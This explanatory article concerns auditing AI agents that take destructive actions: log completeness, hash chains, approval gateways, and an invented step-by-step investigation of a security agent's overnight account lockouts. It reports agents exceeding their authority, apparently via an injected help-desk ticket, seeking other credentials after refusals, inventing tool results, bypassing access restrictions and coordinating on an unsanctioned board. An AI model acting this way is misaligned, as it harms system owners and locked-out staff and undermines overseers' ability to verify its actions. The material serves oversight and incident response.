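| Dimension | What the auditor has to establish | How the evidence can fail |
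|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The log contains the call but not the account number |
| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances | A blocked first attempt is missing, so a retry looks like a routine operation |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a stated rule | The rule requires an approval, but the log has no field for one |
| Responsibility attribution | Which people and components were involved | The log contains the last agent but not the one that delegated the task |
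| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues argue that all five are necessary. For the third, they prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. For example, if the entries lack account numbers, nobody can use them to check whether an agent followed a rule against disabling emergency accounts, however many entries there are.

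Nian and colleagues' evidence about existing software is less direct. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses but did not measure the projects' logs. They present the weaknesses as a sign that stricter audit requirements are unlikely to be met.

They also tested a way to compensate for missing logs by hiding statistical marks in the text that each agent writes. This method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. But it can't restore a lost approval, check a rule or repair an altered record, so it is a poor substitute for logging destructive operations.

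### Checking a claim about many operations

Companies often make broader claims, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao, who also worked on *Auditable Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if four things are settled before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these four things.

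There are three possible verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy:

- **Supported** means that the evidence captures every action covered by the claim, and that every one complied.
- **Contradicted** means that the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Undecidable** covers everything else, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

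Zhao illustrates the verdicts with invented records of an agent that emails documents. The policy requires a person to approve a grant before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, and the grant must name the recipient and contain the file's hash. The auditor has the agent's log, the authorisation server's log and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. The auditor is checking the claim that every external email with an attachment in March met this policy.

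| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings are not a record of emails |
| For one email, the server logged an approved grant at 10:02:11 and the gateway a matching delivery at 10:02:15 | This email complied |
| For another, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email violated the policy, so the whole claim is contradicted |
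| For a third, the agent's log has no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| The gateway shows four emails where the agent's signed log has three | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the same account |

The surviving records contain no grant for the email whose server log was lost, but the server may have issued one, so the auditor should not call the email a violation. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

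The case illustrates the method but doesn't test it. Zhao proposes testing it by planting known violations, removing some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

A single violation can contradict a claim, but supporting one is much harder. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories that leave identical records. If the claim is true in one history and false in the other, the only sound verdict for an auditor with just those records is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other.

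Zhao uses this argument to show that support is impossible without three conditions. Applied to an agent that disables accounts, it works like this:

Suppose the agent's log shows three disabled accounts, each with a valid grant. The log would be identical if the agent had also disabled a fourth account without a grant and left it out. To rule this out, an auditor needs an independent record that would show the fourth account, such as the directory's own log.

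**Authorisation tied to the arguments.** Suppose an agent disabled account 4711 under a policy that requires a person to approve each account, but the server recorded only that an analyst approved "disable an account". The server's record would be the same whether she approved 4711 or 5203. A note in the agent's log that she meant 4711 doesn't help, because the agent could have written it in either case.

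A valid signature on an agent's log shows that the entries haven't changed since the agent signed them, but not that the log is complete. If the agent acts on four accounts and logs only three, its signature on those three entries is still valid, just as it would be if the agent had acted on only three.

The proofs assume that the independent systems keep accurate records and that the audited agent may omit actions but never invents them. Real agents can invent things, as METR found when it reviewed altered tool results. Dropping the assumption that agents never invent actions would not make the agent's log more reliable, since the agent would have more ways to mislead an auditor. Some contradictions would become weaker evidence, because an entry in the agent's log would no longer prove that the agent had acted, and the auditor would need the directory to confirm it.

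The three conditions are also only a minimum. If an agent can reach the mail system without going through the gateway, the gateway's log doesn't cover every email, however accurate it is.

### What a hash chain detects

Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist alteration. Logs that anyone with access can edit unnoticed rank lowest. Append-only logs, which accept new entries but don't allow deletions, rank second lowest, followed by hash-chained logs and then signed logs. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated partly from the previous entry's hash, so it depends on all earlier entries.

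In a toy version with four disabled accounts, each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the account number and dividing by 97. The first calculation uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Account disabled | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4711 | 0 + 4711 = 4711 | 55 |
| 2 | 5203 | 550 + 5203 = 5753 | 30 |
| 3 | 6120 | 300 + 6120 = 6420 | 18 |
| 4 | 7045 | 180 + 7045 = 7225 | 47 |

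Suppose somebody later changes account 5203 to 5204. The second hash should now be 31, but the log still contains 30, so a check fails. If the person also corrects that hash, the third should be 28 instead of 18, so they have to recalculate the rest of the chain, which then ends in 50.

The recalculated chain is consistent, so an auditor who sees only that version can't detect the change unless another party has kept a copy of the original final value, 47. With this copy, called a checkpoint, the auditor can also tell if somebody has removed the last entry, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the first three still form a valid chain. A signature helps only if the person making the change can't sign the new version too. Real systems use hashes with far more possible values, so nobody can practically find a different entry with the same hash.

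If the agent had disabled a fifth account, 8314, without logging it, the table would be the same. Every hash would be correct, and the final value would match the checkpoint. Only a separate record, such as the directory's log showing five disabled accounts, would reveal the omission.

This limitation matters because agent frameworks seldom have a second writer for their records. In all 16 frameworks that *Hearsay* (2026) examined, only the harness wrote the record of a run. The researchers had five harnesses perform 14 tasks, then asked AI models and a panel of people to answer questions about the runs from the records. Readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten. But even the reader who noticed the most alterations caught only half of those the researchers had made to the records, and the two readers best at naming the fault couldn't tell what a harness had left out.

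The researchers then kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Checking the ledger and the harness's record against each other exposed omissions and additions. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. A ledger of messages to and from the model wouldn't establish what happened in the directory, so it supplements the directory's log rather than replacing it.

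### Storing the evidence before the operation

A separate system can also fail to record an operation, for example because its storage is full. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway between the agent and its tools that checks each request and writes an entry to an append-only store before letting the request through. The entry contains the action, its parameters, the agent, the policy version and the decision, and a hash links it to the previous entry. If the store is unavailable, the gateway refuses the action.

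The gateway also checks the agent's identity, its permissions, the context of the request, any necessary approval, and whether the action fits the task the user declared at the start. An approval works only once and is tied to a hash of the exact action, target and parameters, so an approval to disable account 5203 would not work for account 4711.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 99 scenarios in which authority passes along a chain of two to eight steps, some with the evidence store failing partway | All 99 ended as expected |
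| An agent acts while the evidence store is down | Blocked |
| An agent reuses an approval with different parameters | Blocked |
| An attacker splits a forbidden combination of actions between two sessions | Allowed |
| Destructive tool calls planted in simulated office tasks | Success fell from 38.6% to 4.0% |
| Harmful actions in a public benchmark, many of them single actions within the agent's permissions | 60.4% still succeeded |

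Only the first three results concern evidence and approvals. The fall in destructive attacks came from comparing each action with the declared task, not from storing a record first. The checks also lowered the agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person answering approval requests and by 13.9 points when every action that needed approval was refused.

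Muruaga, an independent researcher, designed the attacks on the gateway and tested it only in simulations. The single harmful actions that got through show that a perfect record doesn't prevent a bad decision. If the agent has permission to disable an account and doing so fits its declared task, the gateway will record the action and allow it.

Muruaga describes the resulting trail as complete because no action runs without an entry, but this is true only of actions that pass through the gateway. Even with a gateway in place, the PocketOS agent could have sent its request directly to Railway unless something blocked that connection. An entry written before the action also proves only that the gateway allowed it. The directory might reject the call, or the connection might fail, so an investigator still needs the directory's entry to confirm that the action took effect.

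The two logs are most useful together. If the gateway's log has an entry with no matching change in the directory, the call probably failed. A change in the directory with no gateway entry is more worrying, because somebody or something bypassed the gateway.

### Delay, adoption and older systems

The automatic checks take very little time. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gateway that checks tool calls and writes signed, hash-chained records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 23.1 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Muruaga reports 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of checks, but this excludes network delays and the time to write to the evidence store. Defender took 128 seconds to isolate the laptop at QNET, so a few extra milliseconds would have made no difference.

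Waiting for a person's approval slows operations, but a company can avoid that by letting its authorisation server issue grants under a policy. Outages are a bigger problem because, if every operation needs a grant and a stored record, an attacker who disables the authorisation server or the evidence store also stops the company's security agent from containing the attack. A company could exempt a few urgent, reversible operations, such as endpoint isolation, and keep their records locally until the store is available again. Those records would be weaker evidence, though the security console would still have its own record of each isolation.

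Adoption will probably be slow. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* cites an analysis that found that 53% of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers relied on permanent keys and 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are second-hand and cover public code, so they may not describe what large companies run internally, but they suggest that many tools would need changes before they could accept a grant.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement takes effect in December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. Many agents that administer a company's systems may fall outside the high-risk categories.

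The hardest cases are older systems that accept only a shared key. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues allows an agent to exchange its own credential for one that such a system accepts. The exchange leaves a record of which agent received access, but if the old system accepts only one key, its log entries will look the same for every caller.

A company can limit this problem by giving the key only to a gateway. The agent presents its grant to the gateway, which checks the grant, logs the operation with its arguments, and then uses the shared key to carry it out. Before relying on this, the company has to replace the old key, because copies may remain in scripts and on engineers' laptops. It should also regularly compare the gateway's log with the old system's. If the old system recorded 12 deletions in a night and the gateway recorded 11, somebody may still be able to reach the old system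 without going through the gateway.

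## Reconstructing one night of account lockouts, step by step

The company in this worked example is invented. Its security agent, secops-agent, responds to alerts at night. Version 7 of the company's policy gives the agent standing authority to disable up to 25 accounts an hour and to isolate any number of workstations. Anything more needs a recorded grant that a person has approved. The limit exists only in writing, because the directory and the security console accept every call that carries the agent's credential. One night the agent disables 41 accounts and isolates 12 machines:

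| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:03 | Alerts about stolen passwords start the agent |
| 02:04 to 02:19 | The agent disables 25 accounts and isolates 10 workstations |
| 02:24 | The on-call responder approves a grant for 14 named accounts |
| 02:24 to 02:31 | The agent disables those 14 |
| 02:38 | The agent disables two more, including 4711, the head of payroll |
| 02:46 | The agent isolates a file server after an analyst types "yes, go ahead" in the chat window |
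| 03:17 | The agent isolates the payroll server |
| 03:40 | The head of payroll, who has a payment run to finish by 06:00, calls the help desk |

At 03:40 the responder knows only that the head of payroll can't sign in and that the payroll server is unreachable, and has to work out the rest of this table.

Three official documents cover parts of the work. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson and colleagues, 2025) gives general guidance for any security incident. The voluntary October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA deal with agents. They are mainly for developers, but NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses agents to adopt them.

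The third document is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published in May 2026. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, this company should not have let an agent isolate servers at all.

More specific guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the May 2026 workshop, lists updating the general guidance and working on evidence collection among future tasks.

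### Stopping the agent without erasing its state

Killing the agent's process would stop it, but could also erase its context, the tool calls waiting in its queue and any log entries that the harness had not yet saved. Revoking its credential first would preserve all of that, but an agent that meets a refusal may look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did. The responder therefore freezes the agent before doing anything else:

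1. Suspend the virtual machine that runs the harness, which halts the agent and keeps its memory.
2. Disable the agent's service account and its key for the security console, and revoke its tokens. Deleting the service account could also delete the list of its roles, which is the evidence of its technical permission.
3. Switch off the rule that starts the agent, so that the next alert doesn't launch a new session.
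4. Copy the suspended machine with its memory, export the queue, and only then cancel the waiting calls.

The copy of the memory may contain working passwords and tokens, so it needs at least as much protection as the original machine. If the harness runs on a provider's systems, the company probably can't suspend it, and would have to revoke the credentials first and ask the provider to preserve the session.

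Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, recommends a tested procedure for halting an agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions. Testing matters because few people will work out at 03:40 how to suspend a machine without losing the contents of its memory.

NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to apply all ten of their practices throughout an incident and to build, before any incident, ways to block or terminate agents quickly. Their response stage lists evidence collection (practice 5) before shutdown (practice 6), but organisations do not have to leave an agent running while investigators collect evidence.

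There are two arguments for waiting to stop the agent. Security Magazine, summarising an older joint advisory from government agencies, lists acting on affected systems too early as a common mistake, because an intruder may notice and change tactics. This risk matters less when stopping the company's own agent, which is still locking people out. The second argument is that the stolen passwords may be real and stopping the agent removes the company's night-time defence, so an analyst has to take over the alerts as soon as it stops.

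The responder also needs authority to stop the agent. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October practices call for shutdown policies and for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. At an ordinary company, it makes more sense to let the on-call responder pause the agent immediately and leave the restart to an executive, since a pause is easy to reverse.

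### Restoring critical access

The responder has to decide what access to restore before establishing who authorised what, because the payment run can't be delayed. That decision depends on who needs access before morning and whether restoring it is safe. Knowing whether the agent had authority to disable account 4711 doesn't settle whether restoring it is safe, since the agent may have had no authority and still have been right that an intruder had the password, or may have had full authority and disabled an account that was safe.

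For account 4711, the responder checks the caller's identity, ends any open sessions, sets a new password and enables the account. The payroll server's owner decides whether to reconnect it, and could start by allowing only the connections that the payment run needs. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, the first sheet in its Countershift campaign, recommends choosing an everyday task and repeating it after a protective change to confirm that the service still works. Here the task could be a small test payment.

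Restoring access changes the evidence. In Active Directory, for example, each account stores the time its status last changed, so enabling the account replaces the time at which the agent disabled it. Before changing anything, the responder exports the status and change times of all the company's accounts, which takes a few minutes. The export matters if the directory's log turns out to be incomplete.

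Following NIST's general guidance, the responder also records their own actions during the investigation and preserves the integrity and provenance (origin) of those records. Otherwise, someone reading the logs later might mistake the responder's changes for the agent's.

### Saving the records that disappear first

NIST applies the same two requirements, integrity and provenance, to incident data. Investigators must be able to detect any later change to a copy, and they must know which system it came from, who collected it, and when. They hash every file, record those details beside the hash, and store the files where neither the agent nor its administrators can alter them.

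The order of collection depends on how soon each record could disappear, not on how useful it looks:

1. **The agent's memory and queue**, which are already safe in the copy of the suspended machine.
2. **The conversation**, including any summaries the harness made and the messages they replaced. Restarting or rolling back the agent could overwrite these.
3. **The directory's logs.** Windows security logs have a fixed maximum size and by default overwrite their oldest entries. In Active Directory, each domain controller records the changes made through it, so investigators have to collect the logs from all of them.
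4. **Suppliers' records.** A request to preserve them costs nothing, and the supplier's deletion schedule is already running.
5. **The policy, the agent's settings, the on-call rota and the inventory of machines.** These would normally last for years, but somebody may "fix" the policy at 09:00 and overwrite the version that applied overnight.

The FBI also tells responders to save sign-in and administrative records before newer entries overwrite them, which could happen within hours on a busy network.

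Investigators should save records before they form a theory. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post about AI governance, puts preservation first so that a preferred explanation doesn't become the official one. In this case, payroll staff are the first to notice the lockouts, so the obvious explanation at 04:00 is that the agent ran out of control. An investigator who believed that might save the payroll records and neglect those for the 25 accounts that the agent disabled under the policy.

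SANS, the security training organisation, asks in its readiness checklist whether you could prove that nobody tampered with your evidence, or only say that you found no sign of tampering. A hash calculated at 04:10 can prove that a file hasn't changed since then, but it can't rule out changes in the two hours before, when the agent was running. For those hours, the investigators depend on the agent having had no way to edit the file.

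The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. In their example, an agent that installs updates has broad access to files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

The main records for this case are as follows:

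| Record | Writer | Question it answers | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory log | The directory | Which accounts lost access, when, and through which credential? | No request, rule or approval |
| Console log | The security console | Which machines did the agent isolate, and for how long? | No reason for the isolation |
| Inventory of machines | The IT department | Was the machine a workstation or a server? | Entries are out of date |
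| Agent log | The harness | What started the work, what did the agent read, and which calls did it make? | Missing or altered entries |
| Grant log | The authorisation server | Who approved what, for which targets, and until when? | Outages, or grants without targets |
| Policy history | The policy's owner | What could the agent do unaided that night? | Only the current version survives |
| On-call rota | The security manager | Did the approver have authority to approve? | Nobody recorded a late swap |
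| Help-desk tickets | Employees and automated systems | Who wrote the text that the agent read? | Later edits, or a stolen account |
| Supplier's log | The model or software company | Which model ran, and what text did it receive? | Early deletion, or no access for the customer |

Many companies would struggle to fill in the rows about the agent. Amazon Web Services (2026), in slides hosted by NIST, reports that customers lack logs of prompts and responses, a history of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. If a company wasn't already collecting these records when an incident happened, it can't recover them later.

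### Listing the operations from the independent records

The investigators start with the directory and console logs, because the agent can't alter them. They search for every account disabled between 02:00 and 03:40, regardless of who disabled it, because searching only for secops-agent would miss anything the agent did with a credential it found elsewhere.

The search returns 44 accounts. The personnel department's script disabled three of them at 02:30 because the employees had left the company, and the personnel records confirm this. The entries for the other 41 carry the agent's identifier. The console lists 12 isolations, all by the agent.

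The policy treats workstations and servers differently, but the console doesn't reliably distinguish them. The investigators therefore check their hardware inventory, where they find 10 workstations and two servers. If the inventory had still listed the payroll server as an office computer, its previous use, they would have concluded that the policy covered isolating it. NIST recommends keeping hardware inventories current and updating them automatically.

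The investigators also compare the systems' clocks, because a small difference can make an operation appear to come before its approval. According to the authorisation server, the responder approved the grant for 14 accounts at 02:24:10. The directory shows the first of those accounts disabled at 02:24:02, eight seconds before the approval. But the directory's clock was 20 seconds slow, so the corrected time is 02:24:22, 12 seconds after the approval.

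### Matching them to the agent log

The agent log contains 43 calls to disable an account, two more than the number of accounts the agent disabled. The investigators match the calls with the directory's entries by their correlation identifiers and find an explanation for both extra calls:

- One call timed out and the harness sent it again, although the directory had already made the change.
- The directory refused the other, at 02:33, because the target was an emergency administrator account that the agent's role could not modify.

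The refused call changed nothing, so it isn't one of the 41 operations, but it belongs in the findings. NIST, NSA and CISA class such events as near-misses, meaning occurrences that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If the agent's role had been slightly broader, the company might have lost the account it keeps for emergencies.

Every operation in the directory and the console has a matching call in the agent log. If the directory had shown a 42nd account disabled under the agent's identifier, the investigators would have had to consider whether the agent log was incomplete or somebody else had used the credential. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend making this comparison as part of routine monitoring, with several independent systems checking agents' reports against system logs. A company that ran the comparison every few minutes could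 have noticed the two extra accounts at 02:38, an hour before the head of payroll called.

The agencies also warn that logs from multi-agent systems can be too fragmented to explain an outcome. This case is simple in that respect because one agent did everything.

### Finding the authority for each operation

The investigators now look for evidence that each of the 53 operations was authorised. Goli says a record of authorisation should contain the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any required human approval. None of the company's logs contains all four, so the investigators combine several.

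The policy covers the first 25 accounts. The policy history shows that version 7 was in force, and the directory log shows that the agent disabled no other accounts in the preceding hour. It doesn't matter here whether an "hour" means a clock hour or any period of 60 minutes, because all 41 operations fit within both. It would have mattered if the agent had disabled the last two accounts at 03:02. Under a clock-hour limit, the allowance would have restarted at 03:00, but under a rolling limit, the 39 accounts disabled in the previous 60 minutes would still have counted.

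A grant covers the next 14 accounts. The investigators compare its list with the directory's entries account by account, instead of just checking that both contain 14. They also confirm that the grant had not expired and that the person who approved it was on call that night. The last check matters because anyone with access to the authorisation server might be able to click "approve". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents should delegate only with expiry times and recorded chains of grants. These would let an investigator make similar checks on each agent in a chain.

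The last two accounts locked were over the limit and not covered by the grant. This shows a violation only if the authorisation server's log is complete for that hour, since a missing entry could have authorised them. The server numbers its entries, and those between 02:00 and 03:00 run from 8,801 to 8,846 without a gap. None of them is a grant for either account.

The likely cause is a help-desk ticket that the agent read at 02:36, according to its log. In the ticket, someone asked the security team to disable both accounts. Nobody could extend the agent's authority by writing a ticket, so the verdict doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the investigators still have to trace the ticket, because an intruder may have written it to lock out the head of payroll during a payment run. If so, the agent followed an adversary's instruction, and other tickets may contain similar instructions.

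This resembles what the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that somebody uses to do what they couldn't do themselves. They warn that the resulting logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The directory entry for account 4711 has the same form as the entries for the 39 accounts the agent had authority to disable.

**The 10 workstations** fall under the policy, which sets no limit on their number.

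The only evidence that anyone authorised isolating the file server is the analyst's "yes, go ahead". The analyst clearly wanted the server isolated and may have been right to, but the policy requires a recorded grant for servers, and the complete log for that hour contains none. The company could prevent a repeat by having the harness request a grant after each confirmation, as the IETF draft requires.

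**The payroll server** is the one case where the surviving records don't show whether the isolation was authorised. The authorisation server's disk failed after 03:00, and the first surviving entry after that is number 8,903, so 56 entries, from 8,847 to 8,902, were lost. The agent log gives a grant number for the isolation, but the agent or the harness could have written that number without a grant. The console's acceptance of the call isn't evidence of a grant either, because the console never checks for one.

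Before giving up, the investigators look for a backup of the server, which could settle the question, and for the approval request on the responder's phone. A recorded "approve" on the phone would be good evidence of what the responder decided, but the investigators would still have to establish that the server issued the grant. They find neither a backup nor the request, and the responder, who handled dozens of notifications that night, can't remember what they decided.

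### The verdicts, and how missing records change them

| Operations | Authority found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 25 accounts | Version 7 of the policy | Complied |
| 14 accounts | Grant from the on-call responder | Complied |
| 2 accounts | None | Violated the policy |
| 10 workstations | Version 7 of the policy | Complied |
| File server | Chat confirmation, no grant | Violated the policy |
| Payroll server | Unknown, because the grant log is missing | Undecidable |

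In total, 49 operations complied with the policy, three violated it, and one cannot be judged either way. The three violations contradict the broader claim that the agent stayed within its authority all night.

These verdicts depend heavily on two records. Suppose first that the directory log is missing and nobody exported the accounts' status before restoring access. The agent log still lists 41 disabled accounts, but the investigators can't rule out a 42nd that the agent didn't record.

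A hidden operation early in the hour would have used up part of the allowance, so the investigators can no longer show that the first 25 accounts were within it. The grant still lists the 14 accounts, but the only evidence that the agent waited for the approval is its own log. Locking the last two accounts remains a violation only if the investigators accept that log as an accurate record of what the agent did and when.

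Now suppose that the directory log survives but the policy history doesn't. The company finds two versions of the policy and can't establish when the newer one took effect. Version 7 allows 25 accounts an hour and version 6 allowed 10. The other rules are the same. Any verdict that is the same under both versions still holds:

| Operations | All records except the lost grant log | Directory log also missing | Policy version also unknown |
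|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 accounts | Complied | Undecidable | Complied |
| Next 15 accounts | Complied | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| 14 accounts with a grant | Complied | Undecidable | Complied |
| Last 2 accounts | Violated | Violated, if the agent log is accurate | Violated |
| 10 workstations | Complied | Complied | Complied |
| File server | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Payroll server | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

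Without the directory log, the number of undecidable operations rises from one to 40. If the investigators don't know which version of the policy was in force, the number rises only to 16, because they still have the text of both versions. If they had neither text, they couldn't say whether the agent had needed a grant for any operation.

If the directory log were missing, the early export of the accounts' status would replace much of the lost evidence. It shows when each account was last enabled or disabled, and it comes from a source the agent can't alter. It wouldn't identify the credential, so the investigators would still rely on the agent log to attribute the changes to the agent. But they could establish from the export that the 14 accounts lost access after the approval, and that no other accounts were still disabled when the responder took it.

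The verdicts also help the company decide when to restart the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA make it a separate practice to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. The directory could refuse to disable a 26th account within an hour unless the call includes a valid grant, and the console could require a valid grant before isolating a server. Those checks would have stopped the agent from disabling the last two accounts or isolating the file server, regardless of what was written in the ticket or the chat.

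### How long the records have to last

This investigation started within two hours. Many start much later, and by then the length of time for which a company keeps its logs can determine the result:

| Source of the period | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | At least 90 days | Sign-in and administrative logs, as advice |
| Older joint advisory | At least one year | Critical logs, as advice |
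| EU AI Act | At least six months | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems, as a legal duty |
| OpenAI's default for its programming interface | 30 days | The provider's copy |

The last figure comes from Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a post on a small security blog. The post also says that OpenAI keeps nothing for customers on zero-retention terms.

A real case from 2026 suggests that 90 days is too short a time to keep logs. According to Goli, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. An organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had six days left to save them. A provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted its copy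 almost eight weeks earlier. A year is a more sensible minimum for records of destructive operations, because they are few and take up little space.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can record events. Article 19 requires the provider of such a system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each is responsible only for the logs under its control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. All three requirements start on the same dates, which for the uses listed in the Act means December 2027.

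Neither duty would be likely to apply to the company's security agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but its introductory text says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An agent whose only job is to contain attacks is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, even at a power company, so Europe's logging rules probably won't require companies to keep the records that this investigation needed.

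Keeping logs also doesn't guarantee that anyone can use them. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, released in August 2026, which centres on whether an organisation can reconstruct an attack from its logs. CISA wrote it for federal agencies but encourages others to measure themselves against it. A company can run a similar test by having its agent disable a few practice accounts, some without a grant, and asking a colleague who doesn't know which ones had grants to produce the table of verdicts.

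### Records that belong to suppliers

In the example, the company runs the harness itself and can copy everything the agent read. If a software supplier had run it, the supplier would hold the conversation, the settings and perhaps the approvals. The model's provider would hold another copy of the text and know which version of the model had answered. Without these records, the investigators could list all 53 operations from their own logs but might never find the help-desk ticket.

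A customer's access depends mainly on its contract. NIST recommends that requirements for suppliers include disclosing incidents and sharing information, and that relevant suppliers take part in planning, response and recovery. For an agent, a useful contract would oblige the supplier to:

- suspend deletion within hours of a request;
- hand over the complete session, with tool results and summaries;
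- identify the model version and the harness settings in use at the time;
- state which records it never kept, so that investigators don't mistake a missing record for a missing event.

The company can also reduce its dependence on suppliers. Darinor recommends copying every context and tool call as it passes through the harness. This works only if the company controls the harness or can get a live feed from it. The copy should go straight to storage that the harness can't change.

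People outside the contract are much worse off. Suppose the payroll server also processed wages for another firm, whose employees were paid late. That firm has no contractual right to get the agent log from the agent's supplier. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

The practices include coordination with affected parties and a channel through which third parties can report incidents and send information to the organisation that runs the agent. But the practices are voluntary, so they give an outsider no right to any record. The EU AI Act lets competent authorities request the logs of high-risk systems, but that power doesn't give victims access to them. An outsider may have to sue for the records, and the provider's copy could be gone before a court orders its disclosure.

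Suppliers have good reason not to release a full session, which can contain other customers' data, employees' messages and details of the company's defences. The second firm only needs to know when the agent isolated the server, whether anyone had authorised it to do so, and when service returned. The company could answer those three questions with the supporting log entries, and admit that the grant log no longer exists.

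When the parties don't trust each other, an independent investigator who can read the full records is a better solution. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, took on this role after OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face in July. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, which Hugging Face could hardly have learned from its own logs. Johnson reports that critics question why AI companies rely on a few small research organisations instead of established incident-response firms. Either kind of investigator would need full access, and the victim should have a say in who is chosen.

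### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

The text the agent had read was the most useful record for explaining the two extra accounts, but it is also the most intrusive to keep. A security agent's context can include employees' emails, suspicions about named people, and passwords pasted into tickets. If the company stores every context for a year, the next intruder could steal that material, and the company could use it to monitor its own staff.

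The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests that if a prompt is too sensitive to store in full, a company can redact personal data and secrets, or keep a hash of the prompt with the time, user and model. It also recommends recording the version of the system prompt, which reveals little about individuals.

A hash is useful only if somebody else still has the text. In the example, the investigators could calculate the hash of the help-desk ticket and confirm that the agent had read exactly that version. If its author had deleted or edited the ticket, they couldn't have recovered the original text from the hash. Hashes can also reveal short prompts. Anyone who guesses that a prompt has the form "disable 4711" can calculate the hashes for all 10,000 four-digit account numbers and see which one matches. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

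If the redaction software replaces every account number with "[removed]", the investigators can't tell whether the ticket mentioned account 4711. The software should instead give each person or account a consistent substitute, such as "account-A", and store the list of substitutes separately. The company could then require two people to agree before anyone looks up a name.

Goli argues that an agent that summarises public documents needs less monitoring than one that can modify records or reach production systems. The same reasoning applies to different sessions of a single agent. The harness could delete the full context of most sessions after a few weeks, but keep it, encrypted, for a year if the agent carried out or attempted a destructive operation. The session from this night would qualify for the longer period at 02:04, when the agent disabled its first account, and the saved context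 would include the ticket it read at 02:36.
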